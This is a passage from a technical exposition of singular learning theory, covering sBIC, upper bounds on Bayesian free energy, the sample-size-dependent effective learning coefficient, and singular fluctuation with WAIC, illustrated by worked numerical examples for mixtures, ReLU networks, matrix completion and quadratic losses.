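The remainder caused problems when statisticians tried to use the formula to choose between models. Both λ and m depend on the unknown true distribution, and they can change abruptly when it changes only slightly. For a mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, unknown means and an unknown mixing weight, λ is 3/4 if the data come from one Gaussian and 3/2 if they come from two, however close together the two are. Estimating the true distribution and using its λ is therefore unreliable near a singularity.

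The singular Bayesian information criterion, or sBIC, of Drton and Plummer averages over the possibilities instead. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, gives a compact account. For a model M_i and each candidate M_j contained in it (M_i itself included), let

L_ij = p(data | ŵ_i) · n^(−λ_ij) (log n)^(m_ij−1)

where λ_ij and m_ij are the values for M_i when the truth lies in M_j. The approximate evidence S_i is the average of the L_ij, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the M_j. Those probabilities depend on the evidences one is trying to find, so the method puts the S_j in their place and solves the resulting equations.

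Suppose the candidates are one Gaussian with unknown mean and the mixture of two, equally probable beforehand. The equation for the mixture is a quadratic,

S₂² + (S₁ − L₂₂) S₂ − L₂₁S₁ = 0

If both models fit 100 data points equally well, the positive root gives the mixture a penalty of 3.7 nats. The penalty would be 6.9 nats under BIC and 3.5 nats under the formula with λ = 3/4.

sBIC does not estimate the order-one remainder. It matches the log evidence up to an error that stays bounded as n grows, as BIC does for regular models. (WBIC, Watanabe's criterion based on posterior sampling, has an error of order √log n in singular models.) sBIC's bounded error may be good enough for models with a handful of parameters. Drton and Plummer simulated the three-parameter mixture, with 200 data sets at each of six sample sizes from 50 to 100. The slope of the free energy against log n was 0.81 for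 data from one Gaussian, where theory predicts 0.75, and 1.49 for data from two well-separated Gaussians, where theory predicts 1.5. These results are encouraging at 17 to 33 examples per parameter, but they don't test the constant term, because a constant doesn't affect the slope.

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, are sceptical of the approach. They consider it only an apparent advantage that criteria like BIC spare users the choice of a prior, because the difficulties with the prior disappear only asymptotically. They add that the prior can be very influential in non-regular models and that sBIC is valid only for a compact parameter space. They also ask why not compute the marginal likelihood itself, but this is difficult for a large network. Still, their objection is strongest when d is comparable to n. In the linear model above,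 with the prior fixed, the penalty for a million parameters was either 6.9 million or 0.35 million nats, depending on the scale of the inputs, and all of that difference lies in the term that sBIC omits.

### An upper bound without a limit

One part of the theory needs no large sample at all. For any probability distribution ρ over the parameters,

−log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw ≤ n ∫ K_n(w) ρ(w) dw + D(ρ‖φ)

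where D(ρ‖φ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from the prior. The inequality holds because the right side minus the left side is the divergence of ρ from the posterior, which is never negative. Now fix ρ before seeing the data and average over samples. The left side becomes E[F_n] − nL(w0), and on the right K_n becomes K. The choice of ρ that makes the right side smallest is the one proportional to exp(−nK)φ, and it gives

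E[F_n] ≤ nL(w0) − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

Nagayasu and Watanabe prove this for the realizable case, where L(w0) = S, with the help of an earlier lemma of Watanabe's. The step is an instance of Jensen's inequality, because −log ∫ exp(−f(w)) φ(w) dw is concave as a function of f. The argument uses neither analyticity nor compactness, and d may be a billion. Discarding every parameter with K(w) > ε makes the bound weaker but easier to read:

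E[F_n] ≤ nL(w0) + nε + log(1/v(ε))

Setting ε = 1/n in the inequality proves one direction of the rough volume argument from the first section. Robert and Rousseau use the same prior mass to define a model's effective dimension as the limit of −log v(1/n)/log n. The inequality uses the mass at the actual sample size n, without taking a limit.

The choice of ρ can also produce an explicit constant. For K = a²b² on the unit square, let ρ leave b uniform and make a uniform between 0 and s. The average of K is then s²/9 and the divergence is log(1/s). The bound is tightest at s = √(9/(2n)), which gives −log Z(n) ≤ ½ log n − 0.25 for every n ≥ 5. At n = 1000 the bound is 3.20 nats, and the exact value is 2.09. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that distributions with independent coordinates, as in this example, always give an upper bound of the form λ log n + C for a monomial loss. These bounds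 lack the log log n term, and an analysis of the two-parameter case suggests that no ρ of this kind would recover it.

### The constant in the bound for ReLU networks

The bound E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ' log n + C for ReLU networks comes from the same inequality. Nagayasu and Watanabe pick a set of parameters on which nK(w) is bounded. The weights that copy the true network must lie within about n^(−1/2) of their true values, which accounts for n^(−λ'). The redundant weights lie in fixed intervals, with signs that keep the surplus units switched off. The integral is then at least

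exp(−c) × (smallest prior density on the set) × (volume of the set)

where c is the bound on nK(w). So C consists of c, minus the logarithm of that density, and the part of minus the log volume that does not change with n.

Each redundant weight contributes to C. If the prior is independent across weights and symmetric about zero, restricting a weight to one sign adds at least log 2 to C. Suppose the true network is the 61-parameter one from the first section and the learner has a million redundant weights. At a million examples, λ' log n is 421 nats, but the proof gives a C of at least 693,000 nats. By the identity that links free energy and test error, the upper bound on the average test error over those examples is then at least about 0.69 nats. Averaging the loss over the prior, without any learning, gives about 1 nat if the true function and typical networks under the prior both have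 outputs with mean square 1. With half a million examples, the bound is higher than this 1 nat.

The true constant may be far smaller, because the proof restricts weights that can take any value, such as the outgoing weights of a unit that is always off. But without a better constant, the conclusion that λ' does not grow with depth is not enough to determine what happens when d exceeds n.

Even λ' can grow with the size of the learner if the inputs are unbounded and may be negative. A surplus unit in the first hidden layer may then be active for some inputs no matter what its bias is, so the proof shrinks its outgoing weights at the rate n^(−1/2) instead. Each such weight adds ½ to λ'. For the same true network and a learner with 10,000 units in its first hidden layer, λ' rises from 30.5 to 5,028.

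Nagayasu and Watanabe add that the learner need not represent the true function exactly, as long as some parameter comes within o(1/n) of it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. A fixed learner that cannot represent the true function has a fixed positive gap, so it eventually violates this condition as n grows. The remark is useful for a learner that grows with the sample, but then C may grow too.

### A bound with high probability

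The inequalities above concern averages over samples. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* gives a bound that holds with high probability for a single sample. Let R(w) be the excess risk, which is the expected loss at w minus the lowest expected loss the model can achieve. The loss can be squared error or another function. The Gibbs posterior Π_n weights each parameter by the prior times exp(−ω × total training loss), where ω sets how strongly the data influence the posterior. The main assumption is that, for each fixed w, the fluctuations of the excess loss have light tails and a variance of at most about a constant L times R(w).

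For ω below a limit of at most 2/L, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

∫ R dΠ_n ≤ (A/n) · [ −log ∫ exp(−BnR(w)) φ(w) dw + log(2/δ) ]

where A = 2/((1 − ωL/2)ω) and B = (1 + ωL/2)ω/2. A second form replaces the integral by its expansion:

∫ R dΠ_n ≤ (A/n) · [ λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀ ]

The integral form holds for every n and every d. Its proof bounds an exponential average of the noise separately at each w and then averages the result over the prior. It therefore doesn't need to bound the largest difference between K_n and K over all parameters, which was the obstacle to Watanabe's argument in the previous section.

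The second form is weaker than it looks. The proof obtains it by substituting the asymptotic expansion for the integral and treating the two as equal, which is valid if C₀ is large enough to absorb the error at small n. This C₀ is independent of n but depends on the model and the prior, and hence on d.

The theorem also restricts the temperature. For regression with squared error, noise of variance 1 and functions bounded by 1, the paper's formulas give L = 36, so ω must be below 1/18. The ordinary Bayesian posterior has ω = 1/2, so the theorem covers only posteriors that raise the likelihood to a power below one ninth. The best choice of ω gives A = 144. The excess squared error can never exceed 4 in this setting, so the bound is informative only if the bracket is smaller than n/36.

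### The constant for matrix completion

The paper works out its constant for one family of models, which allows a test. In matrix completion, each example is a noisy measurement of one randomly chosen entry of a d₁ × d₂ matrix of rank r. The learner fits a product UV whose inner dimension H is larger than r. Take a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 and H = 10, which means 20,000 parameters. Then λ = 7,472 and m = 2, while half the parameter count is 10,000. (The formula printed for this case gives 7,471.75 because of a slip in a sign; the minimisation in the proof gives 7,472.)

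According to the theorem, the constant is of order H²(d₁ + d₂) log(r d₁d₂), ignoring its dependence on L and on the true matrix. That comes to about 3 million nats. The leading term λ log n would overtake it near log n = 400, which is more examples than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem's statement doesn't specify the factor in front, but the proof does. With that factor, the constant's main term is 14 million nats, and λ log n would overtake it near log n = 1,900.

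A loose upper bound does not show that the formula fails. The inequality with ρ gives a much better bound for the same model in a few lines. Let the prior on every entry of U and V be uniform between −1 and 1. Suppose the true matrix has factors whose entries are at most ½ in size, with the five surplus columns of U and rows of V equal to zero. Let the noise variance be ½, so that K = R. Choose ρ uniform within ½ of each true entry. The divergence from the prior is 20,000 log 2 = 13,863 nats, and the average of K under ρ is at most 0.278. At n = 20,000, as many examples as parameters, this gives

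E[F_n] − nS ≤ 13,863 + 5,556 ≈ 19,400 nats

This bound is less than a seven-hundredth of the constant in the proof and far below λ log n, which is 74,000 nats. The terms after λ log n must therefore average −54,000 nats or less at this sample size, and the leading term alone overstates the penalty almost fourfold. With a million examples and a narrower ρ, the bound is 54,400 nats and λ log n is 103,200. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows a large negative remainder, but in this model, at these sample sizes, the "O(1)" term is comparable in size to the leading one.

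### More parameters than examples

When d exceeds n, the upper bound that survives depends on prior mass at a finite loss gap. Dividing the earlier inequality by n shows that, in the realizable case, the average test error over the first n examples is at most

ε + log(1/v(ε))/n

for any ε. If one draw in e^(n/100) from the prior comes within 0.01 nats of the truth, the average error is at most 0.02 nats, whatever the number of parameters. A small λ does not guarantee a useful bound, because ε stays finite here. For the matrix model with 10,000 examples, half the number of parameters, the choice of ρ above gives 1.66 nats per example. Simply averaging K over the prior can give less, about 1.4 if the entries of the true matrix have a mean square of 0.3.

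An upper bound cannot confirm the formula by itself. One also needs a lower bound, and the method of *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* yields one for a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power ω below 1. In regression with Gaussian noise and fixed inputs, averaging over the noise gives, for every w,

E[exp(−ωnK_n(w))] = exp(−ω(1−ω)nK(w))

if K is the average over those inputs. Integrate both sides over the prior and apply Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

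−log ∫ exp(−ωnK_n) φ dw ≥ −log ∫ exp(−ω(1−ω)nK) φ dw − log(1/δ)

On average, the left side is also at most −log ∫ exp(−ωnK) φ dw. At ω = ½, the two population integrals have n/4 and n/2 in the exponent, so replacing K_n with K has the same effect as changing the sample size by at most a factor of two, apart from the log(1/δ) term. This holds for any number of parameters.

The free energy formula concerns the ordinary posterior, ω = 1, where the factor 1 − ω is zero. There, the average of exp(−nK_n(w)) equals 1 for every w, because it is the expected likelihood ratio. The lower bound reduces to −log(1/δ), which gives no information about the penalty.

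## The effective learning coefficient at a given sample size

The free energy formula uses one number, λ, for the growth of the complexity penalty at every sample size. But the penalty also has a rate of growth at each particular n, and this rate can be far from λ. Let A(n) be the penalty computed with the population loss gap K. Its slope against log n is the effective learning coefficient, λ(n):

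A(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

λ(n) = dA/d log n = n⟨K⟩

Here ⟨K⟩ is the average of K over the distribution proportional to exp(−nK)φ, which is the posterior without its sampling noise. For a fixed model that satisfies the theory's assumptions, λ(n) tends to λ as n grows. Even when λ(n) is close to λ, λ log n can differ from the penalty by a large constant.

The second equation also corrects the rough volume argument for large models. The average loss gap is λ(n)/n rather than about 1/n. In a regular model with a million parameters, the gap is 500,000 times larger than 1/n once n is large enough.

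*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar coefficient directly from volume, λ(ε) = d log v(ε)/d log ε. It calls 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count, which is meant to count the parameters that change a network's behaviour by more than some noise level ε. It leaves the choice of ε as an open problem. λ(n) is exactly a weighted average of λ(ε), with weights proportional to exp(−nε)v(ε), so the sample size determines which range of loss levels contributes most.

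### Sample size as inverse temperature

In statistical physics, a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The posterior has the same form, with the loss as the energy, the prior as the density of states and n as 1/T. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, use this analogy to define a "learning capacity", the counterpart of heat capacity. Heat capacity measures how fast a system's energy rises with temperature. Learning capacity measures how fast the test loss falls as examples arrive. For the penalty A(n) it is

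C(n) = −n² d²A/dn² = λ(n) − dλ/d log n

λ(n) is n times the mean of K, and C(n) is n² times its variance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) points out that the mean and variance have the same limiting coefficient but differ at finite n. For K = a²b² and n = 1000, λ(n) is 0.387 and C(n) is 0.375.

The equipartition theorem of classical physics assigns a heat capacity of ½ to each degree of freedom whose energy is quadratic. A regular model with d parameters likewise has a learning capacity that tends to d/2, and for a singular model the limit is λ. The best-known failure of equipartition in physics is freeze-out, in which a degree of freedom stops contributing to the heat capacity. The positions of gas molecules in a box, for example, contribute nothing because the walls already confine them.

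In inference, the prior takes the place of the walls. LaMont and Wiggins work out the case of d unknown means, each measured with noise variance σ² and each with a Gaussian prior of variance σ_φ². With N₀ = σ²/σ_φ², the number of observations that would be as informative as the prior, the capacity is

C(n) = (d/2) / (1 + N₀/n)²

If the noise has standard deviation 10 and the prior has standard deviation 1, N₀ is 100. The capacity is then 0.004d at ten examples, d/8 at a hundred, and 0.41d at a thousand. Below N₀ the data barely narrow the prior, so the parameters are frozen. LaMont and Wiggins call this high-temperature freeze-out because small n corresponds to high temperature.

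A singularity can also lower the capacity. The second example models the lifetime of a mixture of two chemical species, with three free parameters: the two decay rates and the mixing proportion. With 100 observations, the capacity is 1.5, the regular value, if both species are equally common. It is 0.61 if only one species is present, because the data then provide almost no information about the other's decay rate.

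Parameters can also freeze at large n if they are discrete. For example, if a mean can take only integer values, then once the data have singled out one value, more data add nothing to the penalty and the capacity falls to zero. Watanabe's assumptions exclude this case because they require a parameter set with an interior. LaMont and Wiggins also found models whose capacity exceeds d/2 at finite n, so one cannot assume that the capacity always approaches its limit from below.

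In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) apply the idea to deep networks and measure capacities under two per cent of the number of weights. They call identifying n with 1/T "just a pattern matching exercise". The match is exact for A(n), since n multiplies K as 1/T multiplies the energy. In the real free energy, however, adding examples also changes the training loss, whereas cooling a physical system does not change its energy function.

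### A quadratic loss, one direction at a time

With a quadratic loss one can calculate λ(n) exactly for any d and n. Let

K(w) = ½ Σ s_i w_i²

with a standard normal prior on each w_i. The number s_i is the curvature of the loss in direction i, in units set by the width of the prior. The integral is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, and each of them equals (1 + ns_i)^(−1/2). Therefore

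A(n) = ½ Σ log(1 + ns_i)

λ(n) = ½ Σ ns_i/(1 + ns_i)

C(n) = ½ Σ (ns_i/(1 + ns_i))²

With all s_i equal to 1/N₀, the last line is LaMont and Wiggins's formula. Each direction adds almost nothing to λ(n) while n is far below 1/s_i, and almost ½ once n is far above it. Its contribution rises from 9% to 91% of ½ as n goes from 0.1/s_i to 10/s_i. If every s_i is positive, the model is regular and λ = d/2, but λ(n) comes close to d/2 only after n has passed the largest threshold 1/s_i.

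How long this takes depends on the spectrum, the list of the s_i. If s_i = i^(−2) and d is a million, the thresholds run from 1 to 10¹². When n is well between these extremes, it exceeds the thresholds of about √n directions, and λ(n) is close to (π/4)√n. For comparison, consider a second model with only a thousand parameters and an exponential spectrum, s_i = e^(−ci) with c = 0.1.

| n | λ(n), power law, d = 10⁶ | λ(n), exponential, d = 10³ |
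|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 78 | 46 |
| 10⁶ | 785 | 69 |
| 10⁸ | 7,804 | 92 |
| 10¹⁰ | 73,556 | 115 |
| 10¹² | 392,699 | 138 |
| 10¹⁴ | 498,343 | 161 |
| limit | 500,000 | 500 |

At n = d = 10⁶, the power-law model has an effective coefficient of 785, which is 0.16 per cent of its limit. The whole penalty is 1,566 nats, whereas (d/2) log n is 6.9 million. The expansion for regular models also requires the constant term ½ Σ log s_i, and including it gives −5.9 million nats, although A(n) can never be negative. The upper bound from the previous section implies that a Bayesian learner that can represent the truth has an average test error of at most 0.0016 nats over the first million examples. So this model can predict well with as many parameters as examples, even though it is regular and has the largest possible λ.

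In the exponential model, log(1 + ns_i) is about log n − ci for the first (log n)/c directions and close to zero for the rest. The penalty therefore grows like (log n)²/(4c), and λ(n) like (log n)/(2c), until n reaches e^(cd), which is about 10⁴³ examples when c = 0.1 and d = 1,000. With the same c and d and a million examples, a thousand per parameter, the penalty is 482 nats, and (log n)²/(4c) gives 477. Watanabe's formula gives 6,908 nats without its constant term and −18,117 with it.

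A model can therefore be outside the asymptotic regime with many more examples than parameters, or inside it with fewer. Suppose only 20 of a million parameters affect the loss, each with s_i = 1, and the rest have s_i = 0. Then λ = 10, and λ(n) is 9.99 at a thousand examples. In the linear model of the previous section, the ratio of examples to parameters does determine how accurate the formula is, because every curvature s_i happens to equal 1/d. The threshold is then n = d, where λ(n) is d/4, half its limit.

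In the quadratic model, n should be compared with 1/s, where s is the smallest nonzero curvature, but requiring n to be large compared with 1/s is sometimes too strict. If the million idle parameters in the last example have s_i = 10^(−20) instead of zero, the theorem's λ rises from 10 to 500,000, but λ(n) stays within 0.1 of 10 from about a hundred examples up to about 2 × 10¹³. Over that range the formula works well with a coefficient of 10 instead of the model's λ. Such a plateau requires a wide gap in the spectrum, which neither of the two models in the table has.

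Smooth spectra without gaps seem to be common in science. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews "sloppy" models from physics, biology and other fields, in which a few combinations of parameters determine most of the predictions. The range of a model's possible predictions is long in some directions and very thin in others, and the widths follow the exponential pattern, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. For least-squares models with sufficiently smooth predictions, the paper explains this pattern using rigorous bounds on the widths.

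According to *Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2022), repeating an experiment M times lengthens every direction by a factor of √M, measured in standard deviations. Some directions are commonly 10^(−10) times as important as the leading one, so it would take 10²⁰ repetitions to make them matter. The required data grow exponentially with the number of parameters, as e^(cd) does above. The paper also shows that assuming the limit of infinite data can distort results. Jeffreys' prior, which is usually justified in that limit, pulled the posterior more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit in a model of exponential decay with 26 parameters and 26 measurements.

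### What the training data change

The calculation so far used K, but the quadratic case is simple enough to include the noise. Suppose each example measures every quantity √s_i w_i with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let v_i be the true value of w_i. Write x_i for ns_i. The slope of the expected complexity E[F_n] − nS against log n is then

½ Σ [ x_i² + v_i² x_i ] / (1 + x_i)²

If the true values are drawn from the prior, v_i² averages 1 and the slope averages λ(n), whereas the slope is C(n) if they are all zero. In the power-law model at a million examples, the two slopes are 785 and 392. The slope is approximately n times the expected test error; the relation is not exact because the slope is a derivative rather than the change from adding one example. The same model therefore has about half the test error when the true values are all zero, at the centre of the prior. In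 the limit, where every x_i is large, the slope no longer depends on the true values.

Like the product model, this example has separate measurements for every direction, which most regression problems do not. In a linear model with one output, the training Hessian has rank at most n. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) proves the Bayesian version, that with k parameters and n < k examples, the posterior variance equals the prior variance in k − n directions.

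They build on a measure of effective dimension that MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, following Gull's work on image reconstruction,

N_eff = Σ h_i/(h_i + z)

where the h_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and z is the strength of the regularisation. With h_i = ns_i and z = 1, this is exactly 2λ(n). If one uses the Hessian of the summed training loss, N_eff can never exceed n in a linear model with one output. With c outputs the limit is nc, as *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) notes, and in either case it cannot exceed d.

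The population formula does not enforce this limit and can exceed it by a large factor. With a million independent inputs of variance 1, so that every s_i is 1, and a thousand examples, the formula gives λ(n) = 499,500. But the training data can determine at most a thousand directions, so half of N_eff computed from that data is at most 500. In the power-law model at a million examples, the population formula gives an N_eff of only 1,569, far below the limit of one million, and for well-behaved inputs the population and sample Hessians should give similar answers.

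### Other dimensions that depend on n

Several authors have proposed effective dimensions that grow with the sample size, and most use the same threshold in some form. Chen and colleagues compare their learning capacity with the number of Hessian eigenvalues above z/(2(n−1)), where z is the strength of the prior. In the power-law model at a million examples, with z = 1, this count is 1,414, close to the 1,569 given by MacKay's smoother measure. They also approximate C(n) for small z. In the quadratic model, the first-order approximation is d/2 − (1/n) Σ 1/s_i, which is about −3.3 × 10¹¹ here. Such an expansion holds only after n has passed all the thresholds.

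Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, count the cubes of side about n^(−1/2) that cover the parameter set, with distances measured by the Fisher information. For a constant matrix F, their dimension is

log det(1 + nF/2π) / log(n/2π)

so eigenvalues well below 2π/n hardly count. In simulations with small networks they found that the dimension was considerably smaller than d even for large n. But it is a ratio to log n, and λ(n) is a slope. The power-law model shows the difference: at a million examples, A(n) divided by ½ log n is 227, compared with 1,569 for twice the slope. Berezniuk and colleagues also rescale F so that its eigenvalues average 1. This makes the measure independent of the units of the parameters, but it removes the overall scale on which the thresholds depend. In the linear model with s_i = 1/d, the rescaled matrix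 is the identity and the dimension is almost exactly d at n = d, where 2λ(n) is only d/2.

*Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) studies a related measure that tends to the maximal rank of the Fisher information over all parameters. This limit need not equal 2λ, because λ depends on the true distribution. For a single tanh unit, y = a tanh(bx) plus noise, the maximal rank is 2. If the true function is zero, K behaves like a²b² near the origin, and 2λ is 1. The paper also shows that the dimension is continuous in the Fisher information at finite n but not in the limit, where the rank can jump. λ jumped in the same way above, when curvatures of 10^(−20) replaced zeros. *A Two-Scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (2024) introduces a second, coarser scale on which to divide the parameter set before covering each piece.

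Abbott and Machta's definition of dimension is the closest to λ(n). They define it as the slope of the mutual information between parameters and data against log(1/σ), where σ is the noise level. The mutual information equals E[F_n] − nS averaged over true parameters drawn from the prior. Since repeating the measurement n times has the same effect as dividing σ by √n, their dimension is twice the slope of this average against log n. In the quadratic model with its standard normal prior, their dimension is exactly 2λ(n).

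Samplers that estimate λ often reduce the effective sample size from n to nβ by raising the likelihood to a power β below 1, called the inverse temperature. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe β as a resolution dial. At a million examples, the common choice β = 1/log n reduces the effective sample size to about 72,000, which lowers the effective coefficient in the power-law model from 785 to 211.

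Chen and Murfet also prove that such estimates change little when one removes the weakest statistical patterns from the data, if removing them barely affects the loss and its gradient. This agrees with the quadratic picture, but the proof covers only the narrow case nβM < γ, where M bounds how fast the gradient changes and γ is the strength of the Gaussian term that holds the sampler near the trained weights. In a quadratic model, every nβs_i/γ is then below 1, so no direction has passed its threshold. The theorem therefore does not cover the case where a sampler resolves the strong patterns but not the weak ones.

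### Beyond the quadratic model

A quadratic model has one fixed curvature in each direction. In a network, the curvature at the best parameter may describe only a small neighbourhood of it. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example K = c²w² + w⁴ with c small. Solving K = ε for w² yields

λ(ε) = ¼ (1 + c²/√(c⁴ + 4ε))

which is ¼ for large ε and ½ for small ε. The change happens around ε = c⁴ (the paper prints c^(1/4), but the two terms of K are equal at w = c). With c = 0.01, the quadratic term becomes visible only at about a hundred million examples. A Hessian calculation puts the threshold much too early, near n = 1/c² = 10,000, because it ignores the quartic term that already confines w.

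λ(n) can also approach its limit at different rates. In the quadratic model, each direction's shortfall shrinks like 1/n once n has passed the threshold, but for K = a²b² the shortfall shrinks only like 1/log n. Rescaling the weights without changing the network's function changes measures based on the Hessian, as Maddox and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not change λ(n), provided the prior is transformed along with the weights.

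The largest departures occur when the posterior moves from one region of parameter space to another. In the first section's example, one region had a loss 0.01 nats worse than the other's and a coefficient, λ₁, that was smaller by 10. While the posterior is in the worse region, the penalty is 0.01n + λ₁ log n, and its slope against log n is λ₁ + 0.01n. The slope climbs to λ₁ + 91 by the time the posterior switches, at about 9,100 examples, and then drops to λ₁ + 10. During the switch the posterior is divided between two loss levels, so the variance of K is large and the learning capacity briefly rises by about 1,650. Heat capacity peaks sharply in the same way at a physical phase transition such as melting. An effective coefficient measured just before such a switch would be far above the coefficients of both regions, and increasing n a little would widen the gap.

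## Singular fluctuation and the gap between training and test loss

The free energy formula leads to a Bayesian learner's test loss, but it gives no prediction for the training loss, which is the quantity one can observe. Watanabe's theory needs a second number for that, the singular fluctuation ν. It comes from the functional variance,

V_n = Σ Var_w[log p(X_i|w)]

V_n is the sum, over all n training examples, of the variance of each example's log-likelihood when w is drawn from the posterior. The singular fluctuation is half the limit of E[V_n] as n goes to infinity with the model fixed.

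### Watanabe's relations

In this section the training loss is that of the predictive distribution, the average of −log p(X_i|X_1, …, X_n) over the training examples. For a realizable model, the average test loss is S + λ/n + o(1/n), as in the first section. Under the same assumptions,

E[training loss] = S + (λ − 2ν)/n + o(1/n)

The gap between test and training loss is therefore 2ν/n, which V_n/n estimates from the training data alone. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, uses this to estimate the test loss:

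WAIC = training loss + V_n/n

WAIC estimates the test loss because it approximates the leave-one-out cross-validation loss. For any random variable Y, log E[exp(Y)] equals the mean of Y plus half its variance plus higher-cumulant terms. Let Y be the log-likelihood of one training example under the posterior, and let M be the training loss of a single parameter, averaged over the posterior. The training loss of the predictive distribution is then M − V_n/(2n) plus higher-order terms. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each example from the other n − 1, and that prediction is exactly 1/E_w[1/p(X_i|w)]. Applying the same expansion to −Y gives a cross-validation loss of M + V_n/(2n) plus higher-order terms. The two losses therefore differ by V_n/n, which is the correction WAIC adds to the training loss, up to higher-order terms. The third-order terms cancel in this difference, and for a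 fixed model the fourth-order terms are of order 1/n². The average cross-validation loss is exactly the average test loss with n − 1 training examples.

Only the bound on the higher-order terms requires a large sample. It assumes the posterior is narrow enough that each example's log-likelihood hardly varies under it.

Watanabe tested the relations on a tanh network with 18 weights and three hidden units, trained on data from a network with one hidden unit. Over 100 data sets of 200 examples each, the average test loss was 0.0264 nats above its minimum, and the average training loss was 0.0511 nats below that minimum. The average WAIC estimate of the test loss was 0.0278 nats above the minimum, which agrees well with the measured value at 11 examples per parameter. From these runs he estimated λ ≈ 5.6 and ν ≈ 7.9, whereas both would be 9 in a regular model with the same number of weights.

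However, the agreement holds only on average. Across the 100 data sets, the correlation between WAIC and the actual test error was −0.87. The theory predicts a negative correlation because, for large n, the test error and the WAIC estimate of it add up to almost exactly 2λ/n. When WAIC is unusually low for a data set, the test error therefore tends to be unusually high.

### Why the loss and the prior volume do not determine ν

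The learning coefficient λ depends only on how fast the volume v(ε) shrinks, but two models with the same v(ε) can have different values of ν.

Suppose each example is a noisy measurement of one unknown mean w, with noise variance 1, and the true mean is zero. A uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1 and a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1 give the same v(ε) for small ε, so λ = 1/2 for both. However, ν is 1/2 with the first prior and about 0.20 with the second, because the sample mean is negative in half of all samples, and the second posterior then concentrates near zero and has a smaller variance. The average training loss is therefore 0.5/n below the entropy with the first prior and about 0.1/n above it with the second, although the average test loss is the same to order 1/n.

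The second prior also makes ν depend on temperature. If one raises the likelihood to a power β, the definition becomes ν(β) = (β/2) lim E[V_n], and ν(β) rises from 0.18 for β near zero to 0.25 for very large β, while λ does not change. The test loss then also depends on ν unless β = 1. Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) gives the excess of the test loss over the entropy as [(λ − ν)/β + ν]/n.

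The singular fluctuation ν also depends on the noise. For a regular model that cannot represent the truth, Watanabe's 2024 review gives ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹), where J is the Hessian of the loss at the best parameter and I is the covariance of the gradient of the log-likelihood there. In linear regression with d parameters, if the noise has variance 4 but the model assumes 1, K(w) is the same as with the correct variance and λ is still d/2, but ν is 2d.

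The general formula shows where these influences enter. In the notation of the proof, ν is half the average variance of √t·a(X, u) under a limiting posterior with weights

t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ(u)) du*

The measure du* contains the prior density along the set of best parameters, and the Gaussian process ξ contains the noise. Both are absorbed into the constant term when λ is calculated. ν is still invariant under a change of coordinates, provided the prior is transformed too. But *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) describes the geometrical meaning of ν as still unknown, and *Dead Directions* (2026) stresses that one cannot read ν off a Taylor expansion of the loss, because it is an integral over that limiting posterior.

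Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, instead proposes a physical meaning for ν, identifying it with the second derivative of the tempered free energy with respect to β, a kind of heat capacity. This identity is wrong as stated, though the analogy is suggestive. The second derivative is the variance of the total log-likelihood, whereas V_n is the sum of the variances for each example, so the two differ by the covariances between examples. In a regular, realizable model, the total variance tends to d/2 and V_n tends to d. In general, the total variance tends to λ + ν′(1), where ν′ is the derivative with respect to β, a result of Watanabe's that Imai also uses. For the 18-weight network, this gives 9.2, compared with 15.8 for V_n.

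Plummer's experiments still test the relations themselves, using a mixture of two Gaussians and a regression with a rank-two coefficient matrix, each with 200 examples. The estimate of ν fell smoothly as β rose from 0.25 to 2, and the gap between test and training loss agreed with 2ν/n within sampling error. Both models have far fewer parameters (3 and 29) than examples, so the results provide little evidence about the case d ≥ n.

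### Linear regression with any number of parameters

Linear regression with unit noise and a Gaussian prior allows an exact test at any d and n. Under the posterior, the fitted value for example i is Gaussian with some mean and a variance h_i. The number h_i is also the leverage of the example, the amount by which its fitted value moves if its own label y_i moves by one unit. It lies between 0 and 1. Let r_i be the residual, the label minus the mean fitted value. The log-likelihood of the example is then, up to a constant, −½(r_i + √h_i z)² with z standard normal, and the variance of this expression gives

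V_n = Σ (r_i² h_i + h_i²/2)

When n is much larger than d, the leverages are small and sum to about d, while r_i² averages about 1. So V_n tends to d and ν = d/2, which matches the theory.

When d is at least n and the prior widens until the model fits every label exactly, h_i tends to 1, r_i tends to 0, and V_n tends to n/2. The WAIC correction is then half a nat per example, regardless of the number of parameters.

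Whether half a nat is right depends on what one means by the test loss. Suppose first that the test set has the same inputs as the training set, with fresh noise in the labels. The predictive distribution for example i has variance 1 + h_i, and the squared error on a fresh label exceeds the squared error on the training label by 2h_i on average. The gap is therefore h_i/(1 + h_i) per example, which is also one half when h_i = 1. If the true weights come from the prior, r_i² averages 1 − h_i and V_n averages Σ(h_i − h_i²/2). The correction then overstates the same-input gap by

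h²(1 − h) / (2(1 + h))

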